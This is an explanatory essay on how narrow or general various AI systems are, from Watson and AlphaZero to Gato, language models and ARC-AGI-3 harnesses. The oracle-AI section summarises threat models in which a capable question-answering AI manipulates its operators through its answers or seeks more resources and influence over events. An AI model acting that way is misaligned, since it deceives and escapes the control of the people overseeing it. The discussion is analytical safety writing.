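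A system can also learn to answer medical questions without becoming useful to doctors. A commentator in The Health Care Blog welcomed the evaluation in the 2013 work but asked whether Watson told doctors anything new or changed their decisions in real cases. A doctor who has already identified the likely diagnoses gains little from a machine that lists them again.

Questions about real patients also differ from quiz questions. A *Jeopardy!* clue usually describes one fact about its answer, and a single passage may contain that fact. A patient has several symptoms, test results and past illnesses, and no document is likely to discuss that exact combination. Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2017) therefore built WatsonPaths, a system on top of Watson that broke a description of a patient into separate pieces of information before trying to work out the most likely diagnosis or the best treatment.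 Moving from medical facts to medical cases required new engineering, even though both tasks are medical question answering.

In the best-known attempt to use Watson in a hospital, the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62.1 million on a Watson project for cancer care and then abandoned it. Lynda Chin, then a senior scientist at the center, led the project. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017) reported that an audit found the center had avoided the University of Texas System's purchasing rules. Databahn's *MD Anderson IBM Watson* reproduces a passage saying the auditors also found that the project had not gone through the center's normal approval process for information technology.

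The failure is weak evidence about Watson's abilities, because the audit findings concern contracts and approvals, and a hospital can mismanage the purchase of good software. The cost isn't a clean measure of the engineering either, because Chin also hired PricewaterhouseCoopers to write a business plan for any products that came out of the project, according to a news report carried by MacSurfer. Still, the project shows that a hospital could buy access to a machine that could beat quiz champions and remain far from having a working medical system.

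### Was Watson narrow?

Whether Watson passes Yampolskiy's test depends on whether the name refers to the machine that played in 2011 or to DeepQA, the framework for building such machines. The 2011 machine had quiz sources, quiz training and a betting strategy, and could not have advised a hospital without being adapted. IBM could use DeepQA in a new field by supplying texts, training questions and some new components. IBM sold products for different industries all under the name "Watson", which makes it easy to credit the machine with adaptability that came from the framework and its engineers.

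Redirecting Watson within question answering was possible, but it took considerable expert work, with no assurance that the result would be good. It was still much easier than redirecting Deep Blue. Later language models need far less work to redirect, because a user can ask the same model about a quiz clue and then about a rash.

Outside question answering, Watson remained as narrow as Yampolskiy said. Its method required a question, a short text answer, and stored documents containing evidence for that answer. Driving a car has none of these features. If engineers had connected Watson to a driverless car, it could have talked with the passengers but would not have helped with the steering.

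### Are machines that only answer questions safe?

Watson affected the world only through its answers, apart from pressing a buzzer, choosing clues and placing bets. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) consider a similar limit for far more capable systems. They define an "Oracle AI" as one that acts in the world only by answering questions. They worry that a machine much more intelligent than people could direct the future according to flawed goals. Giving such a machine good goals had proved harder than expected, so they examine whether restricting its actions would help.

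This restriction limits the form of a system's output, not its subject. Deep Blue's output was restricted in both ways, because it could name only a legal chess move. An answer in English can contain a drug dose, a legal strategy or instructions for breaking into a bank's computers, and a reader can act on it. An oracle that answered every kind of question well would be general by Yampolskiy's criterion, at least for work that consists of giving answers, since anyone could redirect it from medicine to law by asking a different question.

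Armstrong and colleagues conclude that an oracle would probably be safer than an AI that was free to act, but could still be dangerous. One weakness they discuss is that a sufficiently clever oracle might manipulate its human operators through its answers. Locking the computer in a room does not remove this danger, because the oracle is useful only if somebody reads those answers. They also find it difficult to specify a goal that would make a powerful system do nothing except answer questions.

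Yudkowsky goes further and argues that an oracle would behave like an agent. According to the Alignment Forum's page *Oracle AI*, he reasons that very few of the many things a system could believe are correct, so an intelligent system must have some process that selects the correct ones. That process is a kind of optimization with accurate belief as its goal. A system with this goal might find that it could answer more accurately if it had more computers or could influence the events it was asked to predict.

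Watson meets the first part of this description, because it searched through hundreds of candidate answers for the one most likely to be right. But it could choose only among those answers, and could not consider whether to acquire more computers. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore requires a system that can not only select an answer but also compare different ways of obtaining one, including ways that involve acting on the world. An oracle intelligent enough to solve hard scientific problems might well be able to do this. Watson could not, because its engineers had fixed in advance how it looked for answers.

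Watson's move to medicine raises a simpler problem, which doesn't depend on the machine having goals. Popular Science pointed out that 80% confidence was enough for Watson to risk money on *Jeopardy!*, but a diagnosis with the same confidence has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. Showing the doctor several diagnoses with their probabilities helps only if the probabilities are accurate. Watson learned to estimate them using questions with known answers, and exam-style questions can differ greatly from the cases seen in a clinic.

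## One method for many problems, from the General Problem Solver to MuZero

IBM used one framework, DeepQA, to build question-answering systems for different fields. Researchers had been pursuing a more ambitious idea since the 1950s, a single program that could solve almost any kind of problem. In 1959, a year after their paper on chess, Newell, Shaw and Simon presented the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which used the same procedure to solve puzzles and prove theorems in logic.

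### The General Problem Solver

The General Problem Solver (GPS) uses a procedure called means-ends analysis. It compares the current situation with the goal, picks a difference, and looks for an action that reduces that kind of difference. If the action is not possible yet, making it possible becomes a new goal.

Suppose a monkey wants bananas that hang from the ceiling, and there is a box in the corner of the room. The monkey is too low to reach them, and climbing on the box would reduce the difference in height. Climbing only helps if the box is under the bananas, so the General Problem Solver (GPS) sets a goal of moving the box. The monkey has to be next to the box to push it, so GPS sets another goal of getting the monkey there, which walking achieves. The solution is to walk to the box, push it under the bananas, climb up and take them.

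GPS did logic in the same way. The web page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces part of a proof in which GPS has to reach the expression "(Q or P) and R". Near the end, GPS has "(P or Q) and R". It detects that the left-hand parts differ, applies a rule that swaps the two halves of an "or" expression, compares again and finds no difference. Earlier in the proof, it drops a goal because it is no easier than one already set.

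The University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* lists what GPS needed for each new subject. Somebody had to describe the possible situations, the actions, the starting point and the goal. GPS also needed a way to identify differences and a table showing which actions might reduce them. For the monkey, the table would connect "too low" with climbing and "box in the wrong place" with pushing. For logic, a person would have to replace all of this with expressions and rules for rewriting them.

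Whoever writes "too low: climb" in the table has already worked out much of the solution. Ernst and Newell called their 1969 book on the program *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving*, and the program's search procedure was general, since it contained nothing about monkeys or logic. But a person had to analyse each new subject before GPS could work on it, and GPS never progressed to real-world problems. Pell's METAGAMER later did more of this analysis itself, though only for chess-like games.

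### AlphaZero learns three games

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, needed only the rules of a game and some minor settings. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) applied it to three games in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess with a larger board, and players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own.

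AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. For each position, the network estimates how promising each move is and how the game will end. The search then explores possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not tried often. Deep Blue's search assumed the best play by both sides, while AlphaZero's averages the network's estimates over the continuations it has explored.

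The network starts with random weights, and AlphaZero plays against itself. After a game, training adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity for each position:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the result the network predicted. If AlphaZero wins a game in which the network predicted 0.2, the first term is 0.64. With a prediction of 0.9, it would be only 0.01. In the second term, p is the network's probability for each move and π is the search's probability for it. If the network gives a move a probability of 10% but the search spends 400 of its 800 simulations on it, the target for that move is 50%, so training raises the network's estimate. The last term discourages very large weights. As the network improves, so does the search, which then provides better targets for training the network.

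The developers reused almost all the settings across games, apart from the amount of random exploration and the schedule for adjusting the learning rate. 5,000 TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, generated the training games, and 16 newer TPUs trained the network.

| Game | Training time | Time to overtake an earlier program | Final match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) | Won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against Stockfish |
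| Shogi | 12 hours | 2 hours (Elmo) | Won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
| Go | 13 days | 30 hours (the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol) | Won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish, a leading chess program. Its chess training took nine hours, but a single chip would have needed about five years to generate the same chess games and nearly 180 years to generate the Go games.

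AlphaZero also received more knowledge than the phrase "from scratch" suggests. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), its search used the exact rules to work out the position after each move and to recognise the end of a game. The developers also wrote a separate encoding of the board for each game. They represented a chess position as a stack of 119 grids, which recorded details such as where the pieces stood and whether castling was still legal. Go needed 17 grids and shogi 362. This was still far less knowledge than Deep Blue's team had put into its evaluation function.

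### A general method and a general trained system

The developers trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well. Such a network could not even accept a Go position without changes, because the two games use different board sizes, numbers of grids and lists of possible moves.

The name "AlphaZero" therefore covers both a general method and several narrow systems. A general method is a procedure that people can apply in many domains, while a general trained system can work in many domains with the same weights. By Yampolskiy's criterion, the AlphaZero method can switch from chess to Go if retraining from scratch is allowed, but the trained chess network cannot. A human chess player who takes up Go can still play chess afterwards. AlphaZero's Go network began with random weights and gained nothing from the 44 million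 games used to train the chess network.

People had to give AlphaZero the rules of each game so that its search could calculate what would happen after a move. MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns a model of the game instead. It converts what it observes, such as a Go board or the screen of an Atari video game, into a set of numbers called a hidden state. It then predicts how this state will change after each possible action, and searches through the predictions. The hidden state only has to include what helps MuZero plan, not everything on the screen. MuZero was still superhuman at chess, shogi and Go, and it achieved better results on Atari games than any earlier system.

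Researchers later extended the method to environments that involve chance and to video compression, according to the references in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024). But the general method again produced separate trained systems. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) note in *A Generalist Agent* that researchers commonly use the same network design for many tasks but train different weights for each, and they give the MuZero work on board games as an example.

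Even the methods are less general than their successes suggest. DeepMind claimed only that AlphaZero could potentially master any game of perfect information, in which neither player has hidden cards or pieces. AlphaZero also needs an enormous number of attempts to learn. It played 44 million games of chess against itself in training, and nobody could let a program practice on that many patients. A hospital would need an accurate simulation of patients instead, and building one would probably be harder than running the method.

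The distinction matters for judging risk. An inspector who examined the trained shogi network would correctly conclude that it could only play shogi, but would learn very little about what its owners could do next, because they would still have the method, computers and staff to train a network for something else.

### Small changes to a familiar game

A trained network can also be too narrow to handle small changes to the game it learned. Kansky, Silver and colleagues tested this in *Schema Networks* (2017) using Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They trained a program on the standard game using A3C, a leading method at the time that learns which actions to take without learning a model of the game. They then changed the game slightly and tested the program without further training.

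In one variation, the researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. A3C averaged 0.6 points when it received only the screen image and 11.1 when it also received the objects' positions. The researchers' own method, Schema Networks, averaged 41.4. It learns rules of cause and effect, such as how the ball moves after hitting the paddle, and uses them to plan. In another variation, a wall in the middle of the screen blocked some of the shots. A3C scored less than 10 with or without the objects' positions, while Schema Networks scored 35.2.

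These results probably exaggerate the failure. The researchers worked for Vicarious AI and were promoting a rival to A3C. They also did not report A3C's score on the standard game, so nobody can tell how far its performance fell. If A3C played that game badly too, its low scores would not show a failure to adapt. On the other hand, the researchers averaged only the best two of A3C's five training runs, which worked in its favor.

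Another of their experiments depends less on the missing score. The programs first trained on a version of Breakout in which six colours of brick earned a point and two colours lost one, with the bad bricks scattered at random. The researchers then put the good bricks on one side and the bad ones on the other. A program that had learned which colours were good should have aimed for the good side. Schema Networks did, but A3C showed no preference.

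DeepMind's researchers acknowledged the same general weakness. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) wrote in the company's announcement, *AlphaZero*, that AI systems could master specific skills but often failed at "even slightly modified tasks".

Goertzel's small-change test captures this weakness, but Yampolskiy's does not, because raising the paddle does not make Breakout a new domain. The weakness also complicates the idea that narrow systems are easy to test, since a tester cannot assume that a system that handles one situation correctly will also handle a very similar one. A driverless car that failed after an equally small change could kill someone.

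### Gato, one network for hundreds of tasks

Reed and colleagues, also at DeepMind, tried to build a general trained system directly. Their program Gato used a single network with 1.2 billion weights for 604 tasks. In most of them it controlled something, such as a video-game character, a simulated body or a real robot arm, but it could also hold simple conversations and caption pictures.

The main difficulty was that these tasks had different inputs and outputs, so Reed and colleagues converted everything into sequences of tokens, the small units that language models process. They divided text into fragments of words and images into small squares. Button presses became whole numbers, and each movement of a robot's joints became one of 1,024 possible values. Gato then learned to predict the next token in a sequence. The surrounding software sent predicted button presses to the game and predicted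 joint movements to the robot.

Gato learned mostly by imitating examples of good play from specialist programs, which researchers had trained separately for each environment. To show Gato which task to perform, the researchers normally started it with part of a successful demonstration.

The researchers scored Gato on control tasks using a scale where random actions earned 0% and the specialist it had imitated earned 100%. Gato passed 50% on more than 450 tasks. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, though it usually did worse than the specialists. When the researchers trained a network of the same design and size on Atari games alone, it beat the average human on 44 of 51. Training a network of that size on many kinds of tasks seems to have made it somewhat less skilled.

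Gato could switch between tasks it had practised without any change to its weights, so it was far more general than any single AlphaZero network. The researchers had hoped to teach it new tasks by showing it demonstrations, but it could read only 1,024 tokens at a time, which was too few for an informative demonstration, so they fine-tuned its weights instead.

In one test, Gato had to make a robot arm put a blue block on a green one, when its earlier training with the arm had only involved putting red on blue. Researchers spent 2 hours and 45 minutes recording 500 demonstrations, then fine-tuned Gato on them and some simulated examples. Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a program that learned the task from scratch succeeded only once in 200 attempts. Gato's earlier training had clearly helped it learn a related task.

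Broad training helped with only some new tasks. Reed and colleagues held back four tasks from the training data of a smaller version of Gato and later fine-tuned it on each. Broad training helped with balancing a pole on a cart and with a simulated assembly task. In a navigation game, training only on similar games worked as well as broad training. In the Atari game *Boxing*, a network that started with random weights seemed to learn better than any of the pretrained ones, perhaps because the game looked very different from the rest of the data.

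*Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from sharing one network among its tasks. Later researchers had more success by starting with a model already trained on language and pictures. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes one such system, GEA, which can control robots, play video games and operate apps on a screen. In a simulated test of finding and picking up objects in unfamiliar places, it succeeded 83% of the time and beat a specialist program that had access to the exact state of the simulation. *OmniActor* (2025) lists two more systems, Magma and NaviMaster, that combine tasks on a screen with tasks in a physical space.

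### Measuring generality

Counting tasks is a crude way to measure generality, because the tasks may be very similar, and some are much harder than others. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure that takes difficulty into account. By this measure, a system is fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low.

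One measure of generality starts with a plot of a system's success rate, ψ(h), against task difficulty, h. The system's capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. M is the area under the curve of h · ψ(h), which gives more weight to success on difficult tasks. The spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²), and generality is 1/S.

Suppose system A does every task up to difficulty 4, half the tasks between 4 and 6, and none above 6. Its capability is 4 + 1 = 5, and M is 8 + 5 = 13. Its spread is √(26 − 25) = 1, and its generality is 1. System B does half the tasks at every level from 0 to 10. Its capability is also 5, but M is 25, so its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and its generality is only 0.2. System B can do some very hard tasks but fails at half of the easiest ones. If system A did every task up to difficulty 5 and none above, its spread would be zero and its generality infinite.

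Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found real programs that resembled system B. In a test of filling in the missing letters in a series, two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet solved some difficult series but failed on easier ones with other patterns. So despite their high capability, they were less general than most of the people who took the test.

The researchers also applied the measure to game-playing systems. To make different sets of tasks comparable, they used a version of generality that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that success does not depend on difficulty. For 23 AI systems and a human reference player on 45 Atari games, average generality was 0.88 when a game counted as harder if more of the systems did worse than the human, and 0.83 when difficulty came from ranking the scores. For 23 systems on 49 games from a video-game competition, it was 0.78. More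 capable systems were at most slightly less general. The results for two computer chess championships are harder to use because the text and the summary table are inconsistent about which championship had the more general participants.

These scores are consistent with the failures in Breakout because they don't measure whether a system could cope with a changed version of a game. A high score on 45 Atari games means that a system tends to succeed at the games that are easy by the chosen standard. Researchers also often train a method separately on each game, as Reed and colleagues note, so a good score may reflect a general method rather than a single trained network.

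Generality in this sense could even make a system safer to use. If a fully general system can do one task, it can do every easier task in the set, so its users can predict where it will fail. This helps them decide what work to give it, but it doesn't address Bostrom and Yudkowsky's concern about how a general system will pursue its goal when it succeeds.

The measure depends heavily on the tester's choice of tasks and difficulty ratings. On a set containing only chess problems, a chess program that solved every problem up to a certain difficulty would have infinite generality, although it could do nothing else. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested only skills that systems already had, and say extending the measure to the learning of new skills would take years of research. The measure therefore does not capture how much effort redirection takes. Two systems could have the same score even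 if one could take up a new game after a short instruction and the other needed 13 days of training on 5,000 chips.

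## Language models, which are redirected by instructions

Gato could not read enough at once to learn a new task from demonstrations. Language models largely avoid this problem because people can describe most tasks in a few sentences. The same network, with the same weights, can translate a letter, correct a computer program or plan a meal, depending on what the user types.

### Why predicting words makes instructions work

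A language model's basic training has a single objective. The model reads some text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This quantity is about 2.3 when p is 0.1 and about 0.7 when p is 0.5. Developers repeat the process over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the Internet.

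This objective covers many tasks because the text contains examples of people doing them. Some web pages give an English sentence followed by its French translation, and a model can predict the French words well only if it can translate. Predicting the last line of a worked sum takes arithmetic. The model also has to infer from the earlier text what kind of text comes next, since the same English sentence might come before a translation, a reply or the next line of a story. An instruction such as "Translate into French" uses this ability by making a translation the most likely continuation, so the user can change the task by changing the input.

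A model with only this training follows instructions unreliably. Given an exam question, it may produce a second question instead of an answer, because exam papers list one question after another. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good responses. This further training makes the model much easier to redirect, though it mostly draws on skills the model already has.

The objective doesn't guarantee that the model will do any of these tasks well. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) points out that even a crude autocomplete program could in theory finish a complex report, but would do it badly. Size makes a large difference. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares how well different sizes of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, did three-digit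 addition. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of the sums right, a version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80% right.

GPT-3 can add, although nobody designed it to. Ganguli and colleagues also found that larger language models were better at recommending products, with very little effort from the researchers and hardly any training data for that purpose. They conclude that a model's developers may not know most of what it can do until somebody types the right input. Deep Blue's designers, by contrast, knew that it would only produce chess moves.

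### AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that could do other work

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which the player types what a character does and a language model writes what happens next. The game's makers fine-tuned GPT-3 on fantasy role-playing and advertised the product for that one purpose. But players found that they could get it to discuss any subject with the right prompts. Ganguli and colleagues describe this as "general backdoor access to GPT-3".

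Suppose a player writes that her character meets a wizard who knows everything about tax law, and asks him how to report income from renting out a room. The story would most likely continue with the wizard's answer, and a model trained on text about tax law can write one. The player hasn't changed the code or the weights, and she may not know how either works.

Fine-tuning had made fantasy stories more likely, but it had not removed what GPT-3 had learned about everything else. Fine-tuning on one kind of text often makes a model somewhat worse at others, so the game probably had less than the full range of GPT-3's capabilities, which Ganguli and colleagues say it carried. Still, the game was not narrow by Yampolskiy's criterion, because ordinary customers could switch it to other domains. Uuk and colleagues contrast it with a facial recognition system, which is useless without a picture of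 a face and cannot be switched to another task by instructions.

Deep Blue's chips had circuits only for chess, whereas AI Dungeon was limited mainly by tendencies that a user could override. Its makers could have added a filter to block other subjects, but the filter would have had to recognise those subjects however a player raised them, including in a conversation with a wizard in the story. They could also have trained a small model only on fantasy stories. That model would have been worse at answering questions about tax law, but it would probably have written worse stories too, because characters in fantasy stories bargain, give directions, treat wounds and argue about politics. To find out what such a product can do, an inspector therefore has to examine the underlying model as well as the advertised purpose.

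### Specialised and general systems in programming contests

If a general model can do a task after a short instruction, a specialised system needs some other advantage to be worth building, most obviously greater skill. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared a specialised system with a more general one on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students. The researchers worked at OpenAI, which made all the systems.

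The researchers started with o1, a language model that OpenAI had trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. To make the specialised version, o1-ioi, the researchers trained o1 further on hard programming problems and wrote a strategy for the contest.

Each IOI problem has several subtasks that earn points separately, and a contestant can submit up to 50 programs per problem. The strategy split every problem into its subtasks and had the model write thousands of candidate programs, as well as programs that generated test inputs. The surrounding software ran the candidates on these inputs and grouped those that gave identical outputs, on the reasoning that they probably used equivalent methods. It scored the groups with weights the researchers had tuned on earlier IOI problems, then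 submitted programs from the highest-scoring groups, starting with the hardest subtask.

OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 contest under the same rules as the students. It later tried o3, a successor to o1, on the same problems. For each problem, it gave o3 the original statement without splitting it up, collected 1,024 answers, and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. A gold medal required about 360 points out of 600.

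| System | How it chose programs to submit | Submissions per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | At random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | Hand-built strategy | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection strategy | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | Most computation | 50 | 395.64 |

o1-ioi could write programs good enough for a gold medal, but it could not reliably tell them from the bad ones. Choosing programs with the hand-built strategy added 57 points over choosing at random. o3 did better without the strategy, partly because it had learned to check its own work. For some problems, without being programmed to do so, it wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, then compared the two programs' outputs on small cases.

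This comparison was not controlled, because OpenAI had trained o3 with much more computing power than o1 and had also used newer data to train the version that took the IOI test. The researchers would have had to test o3 with the hand-built strategy as well to measure how much the strategy helps a stronger model. OpenAI had also trained o3 in programming, so it was more general than o1-ioi mainly in that people had not written contest tactics for it.

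On the contest website CodeForces, o1 was rated 1,673, and extra training on programming raised this to 1,807. With the full hand-built strategy, o1-ioi reached 2,214, better than 98% of competitors. Specialisation had therefore added 541 points, but an early version of o3, the next general model, then reached 2,724.

Engineers kept building contest strategies after o3. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems by adding a selection strategy to gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Like o1-ioi's, their strategy was to generate many candidate programs and group them by behavior.

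A specialised system then beat every student in 2026, scoring 535.4 against the best student's 498.27. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the chip company NVIDIA trained a large language model on solutions to contest problems and ran it during the contest. The run was unofficial and the organisers did not supervise it, though the team says that it followed the students' rules on time, submissions and Internet access. The system used up to 760 high-end processors.

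Most of this system's strength came from searching through many attempts. In each of the first four rounds, it wrote 200 programs per problem, submitted ten, and used their scores to guide the next round. In the last round, it wrote 1,000. With a single attempt at the 2025 problems, the contest-trained model earned 59.4% of the points, less than the 66.0% earned by GLM-5.2, the general model that supplied its training examples. The team then compressed its model to make it faster, which lowered its single-attempt score to 52.8% but allowed many more attempts.

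Ficek and colleagues also ran a version without the changes they had made for the 2026 contest. It averaged 521.72 over five runs, which ranged from 495 to 545.8, so those changes made little or no clear difference. But both versions used a model trained on contest problems, so the experiment does not show how a general model would have done with the same search.

### Olympiad mathematics without translators

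Mathematics competitions went through a similar change. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two specialised systems had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They earned 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof, which combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method, solved two problems in algebra and one in number theory. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem.

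People first had to translate the problems into a formal language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Some solutions then took up to three days, while the students get nine hours.

In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a general reasoning model had solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. The models read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the students' time limit. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI asked former medallists to grade its model's proofs. Google DeepMind had still prepared its model for the contest by giving it a collection of good solutions and some general advice about Olympiad problems.

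With the general models, experts no longer had to restate every problem before the machine could start. But people had to read the models' proofs to find out whether they were right, whereas a computer had checked AlphaProof's.

### Unfamiliar games and the software around the model

Programming and mathematics both have plenty of published examples. Goertzel argued that language models were not general because they could not go beyond the kinds of task in their training data, so a better test would use tasks that the models have not seen. ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, is an attempt at such a test. The games come without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, and the score depends on how few actions a player takes compared with people.

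GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, got very different scores depending on which of two harnesses was used, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets too long.

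| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning before each move strongly affected the model's score in the Standard harness but hardly affected it in the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no extra reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $18,800, compared with $26,100 for the best Standard run.

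OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a plausible explanation, based on tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After each move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in showing that the official score understated its model's ability, but the explanation fits the later results for Astra.

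Neither change gave the model any information about a particular game. The model still had to work out which piece was the player's and what the goal was, but the software let it keep what it had learned. A person who forgot all her reasoning after every move would also play badly, and restoring her memory would not teach her the game. By contrast, o1-ioi's contest strategy contained people's knowledge of how the IOI awards points, and it would be useless in a contest without subtasks.

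Some harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 do more of the task for the model. ARC Prize (2026) gave the first milestone award in its competition to The Duck, an entry in which a small language model plays by writing and running short programs. The harness turns the game state into variables that these programs can use, so its makers had already decided how to represent the board, though they did this once for the whole set of games rather than separately for each.

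The harness raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%, but 37 points of Astra's ability can't be attributed to the harness alone, because the model and the harness depend on each other. Sol also had its reasoning preserved and its history summarised, and it still scored only 38.3%, although on a different set of games. Most of the improvement from Sol to Astra therefore probably came from the model.

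The harness makes it much harder to judge what a model could do when other people use it, because a score obtained with one harness shows only that the model can do at least that well. Anyone with access to the model can write a different harness, which usually costs far less than further training and doesn't require the weights. Strands Agents, which makes such software, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness, compared with a listed score of 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the two scores may not cover the same games. But if the claim is even roughly right, outsiders greatly increased what a finished model could do.

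Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence against Goertzel's view, because it learned the rules of games it had not seen before. In the adapter harness, at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra an AGI. It points out that the games are small, that the same action always has the same effect, and that every game has a fixed goal, none of which is generally true outside the games. Astra is also no longer the newest model, since thezvi calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest at the frontier in *AI #197*.

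### The "no free lunch" objection

Some researchers deny that any of these systems is general, however many tasks it can do. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, base part of their case on the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem concerns programs that search for good solutions by trying possibilities one at a time. It states that any two such programs, a₁ and a₂, perform equally well on average over all possible problems, provided that neither tries the same possibility twice:

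Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here f is a problem, meaning a rule that gives every possibility a value, and the sums run over all such rules. The number of tries is m, and d is the list of values the program finds.

A small example shows why this is true. Suppose each of three boxes contains either one coin or nothing, and a player may open two. If all eight possible arrangements are equally likely, seeing what is in the first box doesn't help the player predict what is in the others. Every strategy therefore finds one coin on average, whether the player always opens boxes 1 and 2 or uses the result from the first box to choose the next one.

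Now suppose that boxes 1 and 2 always match. A player who opens box 1 first should open box 2 if she finds a coin, and box 3 if she doesn't. She will find 1.25 coins on average, compared with 0.75 if she does the opposite. The first strategy is better because it relies on a true assumption about the boxes, and it would lose this advantage if the assumption were false.

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that no system can be good at everything, and that a system does well by fitting the problems it faces. They also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among an infinite number of tasks, each task gets almost nothing. They expect that a machine built to fold both proteins and laundry would fold proteins worse than one built only for proteins, unless it developed specialised internal parts.

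The theorem is correct, but its average gives every possible problem the same weight. Almost all of these problems have no pattern, like boxes filled by tossing a coin, and hardly anyone needs to solve them. The problems people care about come from a very regular world. Objects persist, nearby points tend to be similar, and the same grammar appears in millions of documents. One system could exploit these regularities in medicine, law and programming, and do badly only on problems that nobody will ever give it. The theorem therefore rules out a system that is better than its rivals at everything, but it allows one that is good at every kind of human work.

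The argument from limited resources is stronger because it also applies to useful tasks, but it assumes that the tasks compete more than they help one another. Broad training made Gato worse at Atari games but helped it learn to stack blocks. Internal specialisation also matters less to the user than to the engineer, because a person can still redirect a model with a sentence even if it sends questions about proteins and questions about laundry to different parts of its network.

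Specialised products can outperform general models. Partly (2026), a company that makes software for car repair shops, reports that its model identified the exact version of a car in 19 cases out of 20, while the best general model did so in 4. The company ran the tests itself, and its model had access to licensed data from more than 50 vehicle brands, whereas the general models had access to the open web. The advantage may have come more from the data than from specialised training, in which case a general model with the same data might do as well.

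Goldfeder and colleagues also repeat LeCun's argument that language models are a poor route to adaptable machines because their errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, an answer of n tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, this probability is about 37% for 100 tokens and less than 1% for 500. The calculation assumes the errors are independent and the model never corrects them. But o3 wrote programs to find its own errors and then fixed them, which is probably one reason long chains of reasoning work better than the formula predicts.

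### Hassabis's reply and the speed of learning

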